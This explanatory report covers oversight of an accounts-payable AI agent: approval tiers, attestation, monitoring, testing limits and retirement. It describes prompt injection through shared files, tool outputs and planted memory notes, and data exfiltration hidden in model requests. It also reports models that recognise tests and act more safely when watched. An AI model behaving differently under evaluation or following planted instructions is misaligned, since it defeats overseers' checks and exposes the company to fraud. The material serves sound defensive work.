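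Others want people to stay in charge of irreversible actions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners call for a person's approval before any high-impact action. Anthropic partly agrees, since its announcement of auto mode still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

The two views are compatible as long as irreversible, high-impact actions are rare. A company can then automate most decisions and have people review the few that could do lasting damage. But in the study of testers, people missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, when they had seen few prompts. Making requests rarer would probably help, but not enough to make this compromise reliable.

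The approver also needs a task that produces new evidence. For a payment to a new account, the company could require the clerk to phone the supplier on the old number and record who confirmed the change before the system releases the money. A hurried clerk can click "approve" without paying attention, but would have to invent a name to skip the call. Anthropic's study didn't test approvals of this kind, so it is unclear how much they help.

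Human review also gives a company someone to answer for a large payment. This is a good reason to name an approver, but only if the company gives that person the time and information to decide. Otherwise, naming an approver only settles who will be blamed and doesn't make the payment any safer.

### Tiered approval

In tiered approval, an action's size and reversibility determine who reviews it. Someone has to set the thresholds between tiers, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that an agent's autonomy can be a deliberate design decision, not just a consequence of its capabilities.

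Claude Code's auto mode is a working example. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without further review. So do edits inside the project folder, because programmers can review and undo them. Most other actions go to a classifier. If it blocks three in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. An approval form for clerks could follow the same principle by showing the invoice and the supplier's record instead of the agent's account of them.

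For payments, Bouzoukas suggests requiring human approval above a set amount and a human co-signature on high-impact actions. He also proposes a target of stopping 95% of dangerous actions within about two seconds of detecting them. An automatic block could meet that target, but a human reviewer would need more than two seconds to read an invoice.

The payables agent's owner might set these tiers:

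| Action | Can the company undo it? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Read an order, contract or receipt | Nothing to undo | Software |
| Queue a payment for 16:00 | Yes, until then | Software |
| Release a payment of up to 5,000 euros to an account the company has paid before | Rarely | Software, after a clerk has looked through the day's list and investigated two payments at random |
| Release a first payment to a new account, or one that takes a supplier's total for the week above 5,000 euros | Rarely | A clerk, after contacting the supplier or the warehouse |
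| Change a supplier's bank details | Yes, but not the payments that follow | Two people, never the agent |

The last row shows why the company should judge reversibility by an action's consequences. Correcting a bank account number takes seconds, but by then the agent may have sent money to the wrong account.

Suppose the clerk spends 20 seconds on each of the 40 payments in the daily list, 10 minutes on each of the two random checks, and 15 minutes on each of two held payments. The review would take just over an hour. Approving all 400 tool calls at one minute each would take nearly seven hours, and the clerk would probably have little attention left by the end.

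These tiers handle some of the earlier frauds well. A fraudster who poses as a supplier and asks for a change of account has to fool two people. Even then, the software holds the first payment to the new account until a clerk has phoned the old number. Waiting 31 days doesn't help the fraudster, because the rule depends on whether the company has paid the account before, not on when someone changed it.

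The weekly total mostly solves the problem of split invoices. If the agent splits the 12,000-euro invoice again, the first 4,000 euros might go out, but the second payment would bring the supplier's total to 8,000 euros and be sent to a clerk for review. The rule will also delay payments to honest suppliers who send several invoices in a week. If there are many such suppliers, the company will have to raise the limit for some of them or give the clerk more time.

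The tiers are weakest against small frauds that look routine. Suppose a criminal group controls five approved suppliers. Each working day, a different one sends an invoice for 4,200 euros with a forged delivery receipt, so each supplier is paid once a week. Every payment stays below the limits and goes to a familiar account, so only the random checks are likely to find the fraud. The clerk checks two of 40 payments each day, which gives a 5% chance of picking the false one. If the clerk asks the warehouse and always discovers that the goods never came, the fraud lasts 20 working days on average and costs 84,000 euros. If the clerk only reads the documents and recognises a false invoice as rarely as the testers recognised a dangerous command, it lasts about 147 working days on average and costs more than 600,000 euros.

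## Whether a check stays valid as the agent changes

The company set the approval tiers based on what it knew about the payables agent at the time. Over the next year or two, the vendor replaces the model, a programmer adds a tool, the agent fills its memory with notes, and its owner takes another job. After each change, some of the company's evidence about the agent is out of date.

### From design to retirement

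| Stage | What the company checks | What changes afterwards | Evidence that expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | The task, the systems it needs and the 5,000-euro ceiling | Developers build something slightly different | The design review, wherever the agent departs from it |
| Testing | Old invoices, forged invoices and a payment of 5,001 euros | Someone edits the instructions after the last test | Results obtained with the old instructions |
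| Approval and release | The test report, the permissions and the named owner | Suppliers send kinds of invoice that the test left out | The estimated failure rate |
| Model update | Often just whether the agent still runs | The new model reads the same instructions differently | All earlier results about the agent's choices |
| New tool | Whether the tool works | The agent can combine it with the tools it already has | The prompt injection tests and the list of systems it can reach |
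| Accumulated memory | Often nothing | The agent relies on hundreds of its own notes | Tests that started with an empty memory |
| Change of owner | Whether the directory shows the new name | The new owner doesn't know why the limits exist | The old owner's reviews and promises to monitor |
| Retirement | Whether someone has disabled the directory entry | Copies, keys or scheduled jobs keep working | The inventory entry that lists the agent as gone |

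Evidence about a limit enforced outside the model stays valid much longer than evidence about what the agent chooses to do. When the company tried to pay 5,001 euros with the agent's credential, the payment system refused. A model update doesn't affect that result, because the payment system enforces the limit whatever the model requests. The result holds until someone changes the payment system, the credential or the rule. That durability is another reason to enforce important limits outside the model.

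A model update can change how an agent behaves even if its instructions stay the same. If the instructions tell the agent to ignore small differences between an invoice and its purchase order, one model might ignore a difference of two euros and its successor a difference of 200. Adding a tool that is harmless alone can also create a risk when the agent combines it with what it can already do. For example, an agent that reads contracts could use a tool that looks up exchange rates on the web to send the contract text to an outside server.

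An agent's memory changes without anyone deciding to change it. In March the agent might correctly record in memory that a supplier bills in two instalments. The supplier stops doing so in June, and in July the agent mistakes a duplicate invoice for the second instalment and pays it. An investigator who compares the model, instructions and tools with the approved versions will find no difference.

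### How attestation works

Attestation can at least show a company whether the software now running is the software it approved. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) points out that a credential alone can't show this.

The company could run the payables agent's harness in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer that other software can't tamper with. As the harness loads, the hardware computes a hash of the program.

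The company's verifier, a separate program, then sends the protected environment a random number. The hardware puts this number and the measurement into a statement and signs it with a key that the harness can't reach. Because the number is new each time, nobody can present an old statement as current.

Next, the verifier checks the signature and the number, and compares the measurement with the value the company recorded when it approved the agent. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues call the recorded value a "reference value" in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*.

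If everything matches, a key vault releases a credential or the key that unlocks it. Microsoft's *Secure Key Release feature with AKV and Azure Confidential Computing (ACC)* describes a product that works this way. The product's release policies apply only to keys, not to passwords or certificates, but a company could protect a payment password by encrypting it and applying the policy to the decryption key.

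This makes some approvals expire automatically. If a programmer adds the exchange-rate tool to the harness, the measurement changes, the vault withholds the key, and the agent can't pay anyone until somebody approves the new version. A harmless bug fix has the same effect, so the company needs to approve each release before installing it.

A match shows which program loaded, but not what the agent will do next. The approved harness can pass a forged invoice to the model as easily as a genuine one. Birkholz and colleagues also warn that a system's state may change immediately after it produces its evidence. If the agent passes attestation at 9:00 and saves a planted note at 9:05, the program's measurement will still match.

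*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) shows that verifying an agent's software does not verify its behaviour. The researchers used attestation to prove that an agent's answers passed through a guardrail, a program that checks them for unsafe content or factual errors. Verification caught every simulated attack: 10 changes to the guardrail's code, 100 to the signed statement and 100 to the agent's response. The protected environment added 34% to response times on average, and its server cost 18.5 times as much per hour as a typical small one.

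The content guardrail recognised only 54% of unsafe examples, and 41% of its warnings were false. A user with a valid proof would know that the check had run, but the content could still be unsafe. A dishonest developer could also find wording that gets past the guardrail and still present a valid proof. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against advertising the method as proof of safety.

### Attesting to behaviour on shared computers

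Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, use "attestation" in a different sense. Their system, AEGIS, produces signed records of what the agent does and compares them with limits declared in advance, rather than measuring the agent's software. They call this behavioural attestation. They designed AEGIS for high-performance computing clusters, which are groups of powerful computers that many researchers share.

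In Li and colleagues' threat model, an attacker has hijacked an agent that holds its user's valid credentials. The attacker can plant instructions in a shared data file, in a temporary folder on a machine that runs several users' jobs, or in the output of a compromised tool. Several hijacked agents can also work together. The attacker can send stolen data out inside the agent's encrypted requests to its language model, which the cluster has to allow. Li and colleagues assume that the attacker starts without administrator access and controls neither the job scheduler nor the verifier.

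Before a job starts, AEGIS needs a profile of what the agent may do. The profile covers files, network addresses, tools, running time, memory, and the movement of data between projects or agents. A person can write it, start from a template, or have a language model infer it from the task. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the job's number.

A monitor in the operating system then records when the agent opens, reads or writes a file, contacts an address, sends data or starts a program. Once a second, it sends a signed bundle of these records to a central verifier. The verifier compares them with the profile and checks whether one agent is reading from a place another has just written to. Depending on how severe a violation is, AEGIS can slow the agent down, remove its access to files, suspend the job, or end it and revoke the credentials.

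On real hardware, AEGIS detected all four types of attack in each of three trials. Detection typically took half a second, because the researchers launched the attacks halfway through the one-second interval. By then, between 50 and 519 bytes had left the cluster, which is a tiny part of a scientific dataset but enough for a password or a bank account number.

In a separate controlled comparison, data loss prevention, file auditing and a strict sandbox each caught two of the four attacks. A tool that analysed each agent separately caught none. Turning off any one of AEGIS's four specialised checks let one attack through. One of these checks, a search for known injection patterns, is off by default, so the default settings would have missed one of the four attacks.

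AEGIS raised no alarms on 42 harmless actions, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 7%. At that rate, the payables agent's 400 tool calls a day would produce about 28 false alarms. The same researchers designed the attacks and the defence, so an independent attacker might do better.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is only as strong as the profile. A good profile would stop the payables agent from copying 3,000 contracts to an outside address, but not from paying a forged invoice to the account on file. The profile can also weaken as the agent changes. If the owner adds a web address to the profile for the exchange-rate tool, a hijacked agent can use that address too.

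### When a vendor hosts the model

Many companies' agents use a model that runs on the vendor's computers, so the company can measure the harness but not the model's weights. Jin and colleagues faced the same limit because their agent called GPT-5.1 over the internet. A measured program can show that it contacted the genuine service, but the user still has to decide whether to trust that service.

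A vendor can change a model's behaviour by accident. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that three infrastructure bugs intermittently lowered the quality of Claude's responses in August and early September 2025. Users started complaining in early August, but Anthropic at first found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation and did not investigate until late in the month. A customer's agent could have worsened during those weeks even if its settings and model version had stayed the same, because the bugs were in the infrastructure.

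Customers have continued to notice such problems. Fortune (2026) reported in April that some users had cancelled subscriptions over Claude Code's recent performance and felt that Anthropic had dismissed their complaints.

Some companies reach models through a relay, a service that passes requests to several vendors. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) points out that users can't directly verify which model produced an answer. Comparing answers is an unreliable test because a different system prompt can change them even when the model stays the same. *API-TAIL* (2026) adds that honest providers also alter outputs through undocumented settings.

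An agent's choice of tool may be a steadier signal. *AgentProv* (2026) compares a hosted model's tool choices with those of a trusted reference, and reports that small changes to the prompt rarely affect which tool a model picks. The company could adapt this by giving the payables agent the same 100 invented invoices every week, with payments disabled, and comparing its tool choices with those recorded when the agent was approved. A difference would show that something had changed, but not whether the change was for the worse.

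Stronger evidence generally needs the vendor's help. According to *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026), many verification methods assume access that customers of hosted models don't have. In *IMMACULATE*, Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) propose cryptographically checking a small, selected share of requests, which reduces throughput by less than 1%. If a vendor secretly sent 1% of requests to a cheaper model, fully reliable checks on 300 random requests would catch at least one substitution about 95% of the time. Even proof that the right model answered every request would not show that the model will handle the next invoice correctly.

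### What 300 clean test runs show

The company therefore also has to test behaviour. If the agent handles 300 test invoices without a mistake, the 3/*n* rule puts the 95% upper bound on its failure rate at about 1%. The rule approximates the failure rate *p* at which the chance of a clean result falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 0.01

The payables agent handles about 10,000 invoices a year, so a 1% failure rate would mean about 100 mistakes a year. At a large company whose agents do 10,000 tasks a day, the same rate could mean 100 mistakes a day. The true rate may be much lower, but 300 runs are too few to show that.

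The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, that the test invoices resemble the real ones, that the tester notices every failure, and that the agent behaves the same way in tests as in real work. Relaxing these assumptions can raise the bound considerably:

| What happened in the 300 clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Possible failures in 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| All the assumptions hold | 1.0% | 100 |
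| The tester would notice only half of all failures | 2.0% | 200 |
| The agent recognises 45.5% of tests and never fails in those | 1.8% | 180 |
| The tester ran 30 invoices ten times each, and repeats always give the same result | 9.5% | 950 |

A test can also miss rare or new kinds of input. If one invoice in 1,000 is a credit note, which reduces what the company owes, a random sample of 300 has a 74% chance of containing none. The agent might get every credit note wrong and still pass. A type of invoice that first appears after the test can't be in the sample.

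The average failure rate from a test is much less useful when someone is attacking the agent. An attacker who finds wording that fools the agent half the time can keep sending emails that use it, and half of them will work, whatever rate the test showed.

After a model update, the count of test runs restarts from zero, because the earlier runs tested a different model. The company could have the new version process real invoices alongside the old one, without letting it pay them. At 40 invoices a day, collecting 300 runs takes seven and a half working days. Collecting the 30,000 needed to rule out much rarer failures takes about three years, and the vendor will probably have replaced the model by then.

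### Models that recognise tests

Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a UK AISI comparison of two Anthropic models. When asked after an interaction whether it had been a test, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for the earlier Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested without being asked in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. A tester who relied on unprompted remarks would have concluded that recognition was becoming rarer, although it had more than tripled.

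It is less clear how much models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, finds that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of those where its reasoning did not. Two other open-weight models showed the same pattern. If the pattern holds more widely, simulated tests will underestimate unsafe behaviour in real use.

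The comparison doesn't prove that suspicion caused the safer behaviour, because an obviously dangerous task might make a model both more suspicious and more careful. *SayDo* also concludes that awareness does not seem to influence outcomes systematically. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was in a simulated test where the correct response might be to refuse, then followed the operator's instruction anyway.

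*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness they measure. For example, a model might recognise the format of a well-known benchmark but not a realistic test invoice. The company can make its own tests harder to recognise by using real invoices with small changes and the same mailbox, tools and memory the agent has in normal work. In UK AISI's replays, one model could usually describe an attack as harmful when asked and still carry it out, so asking an agent how it would behave is a poor substitute for watching it work.

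### NIST's review of monitoring after release

If a company can't tell from tests before release how an agent will behave, it has to keep checking afterwards. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) examines how well organisations can do this. The report, which NIST published in March as AI 800-4, draws on three workshops in 2025 and a review of 87 papers.

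Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories. For the payables agent, functionality monitoring checks whether it still pays the right invoices, and operational monitoring checks whether the service stays available. Human factors monitoring covers how clerks work with the agent, security monitoring covers attacks and misuse, and compliance monitoring covers laws and company rules. The last category, large-scale impacts, covers effects on society and matters less for a single finance department.

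They find that best practices and tested methods are still at an early stage in all these areas. Workshop participants said they often didn't know what to monitor and lacked trusted standards to monitor against. Logs may be scattered across several systems. The correct answers needed to judge an agent's work may arrive late or never, as with the forged invoice. A system might also behave differently when it detects monitoring.

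The report collects what experts said and wrote, so it is good evidence that the field has no settled method, but it doesn't measure how often deployed agents get worse. Many participants also came from organisations that build, sell or evaluate AI systems.

One difficulty it describes is detecting drift, a gradual change in a system's inputs or performance. Suppose the payables agent normally sends 5% of its invoices to a clerk, or about 10 of 200 each week. After an unannounced change by the vendor, it sends only 2%, or about four. The agent may have become better at resolving problems, or it may have stopped noticing them. A count of four or fewer also happens by chance in nearly 3% of normal weeks, so an alert at that level would give a false alarm about once a year. Over four weeks the difference is clear, with about 16 invoices sent to the clerk instead of 40, but by then the agent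 has handled 800.

### When to test again

Rao and colleagues leave open how often to monitor, what should trigger a new evaluation and when to stop re-evaluating. Participants discussed fixed intervals, events and thresholds for deviation from a baseline. Each would catch different changes to the payables agent:

| Trigger | What it catches well | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed date, such as every quarter | Gradual changes in invoices and memory | A model update the day after a test, for up to three months |
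| An announced change to the model, tools, instructions or permissions | Deliberate changes, before they take effect | Silent changes at the vendor and notes in memory |
| A failed attestation | Any change to the measured software | Changes to a hosted model or to unmeasured memory |
| A deviation from normal results | Silent changes that affect common tasks | Rare failures, and harm done before the numbers are clear |
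| An incident or near-miss | Weaknesses that nobody thought to test | Everything that has not yet gone visibly wrong |

The best time to run a full test is when a change is announced, because the company can finish the test before the change affects real payments. The company should also repeat a small fixed test every week to look for unannounced changes, and run a longer one each quarter using a copy of the agent's current memory. It doesn't need to repeat every test each time. If the model is new, the company should run new tests of the agent's choices, and if the payment system has changed, it should try again to pay 5,001 euros.

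Microsoft's *Empowering employees and protecting your organization through agent governance* describes how the company's IT department manages agents over time. An agent that only retrieves information from approved sources needs no review. Before Microsoft adds a custom agent to its internal catalogue, staff review it for security, privacy, accessibility and responsible AI. The department registers new professionally built agents and expects them to meet its rules within 14 days. It has found that agents tend to fall out of compliance when those rules change, so it tracks how long teams take to bring them back into compliance.

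Microsoft deletes an employee's personal agents when the employee leaves. Team agents stay, subject to confirmations that someone is still accountable for them. Microsoft calls this "attestation" too, but it is a person's statement, not a cryptographic measurement. It helps find agents that nobody wants or remembers. It can't show that an agent still works properly, since an owner can truthfully accept responsibility without having tested the agent since the last model update. The 14-day target could also be too long for an agent that moves money. If the payables agent went live on the day it was registered, it could handle 400 invoices in the ten working days before the deadline.

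### What retirement must reach

Eventually the company replaces the payables agent and deletes it from the directory, but the agent may have left working parts in many other places.

The company has to revoke every credential the agent could use, including keys in configuration files, its accounts at the bank and on suppliers' websites, and any authority it passed to other agents. It should also cancel permissions people granted the agent to shared files and mailboxes. If the company uses attestation, it must remove the old software's measurement from the list of approved values. Otherwise someone could start an old copy, which would still pass the check, and obtain the payment key.

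Copies of an agent are easy to overlook. Developers may have one on a test server, another team may have adapted one for expense claims, and backups may contain several more. An inventory can help find them. In *Security as the core primitive*, Oberoi (2025) announced previews of Microsoft tools that register agents and manage their identities over their lifetimes. But a registry won't necessarily list a copy made outside the official process, so the company should also search its servers and look for sign-ins with the old credentials.

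The company should decide separately what to do with the old agent's memory. The notes may contain suppliers' prices and bank details, which is a reason to delete them, but investigators or auditors may need them later. The company can keep a locked copy for as long as its retention rules require. It shouldn't load the notes into the new agent without review, because that would carry over the outdated note about instalments and any note an attacker planted.

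An old agent's scheduled tasks can still run after everyone has forgotten the agent. Payments may be queued for release at 16:00, a rule may start the agent whenever an invoice arrives, and a job may run only on the last day of the month or year. Someone has to cancel each of these or move it to the new agent. Stopping the old agent without redirecting its mailbox would also leave suppliers' invoices unread.

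The company can then test whether the agent is fully retired by sending a harmless invoice to the old mailbox, trying each old credential, and trying to start an archived copy in isolation. It should keep alerts on the old identity until at least the next year-end, because a leftover job that runs only at year-end would not trigger an alert sooner.
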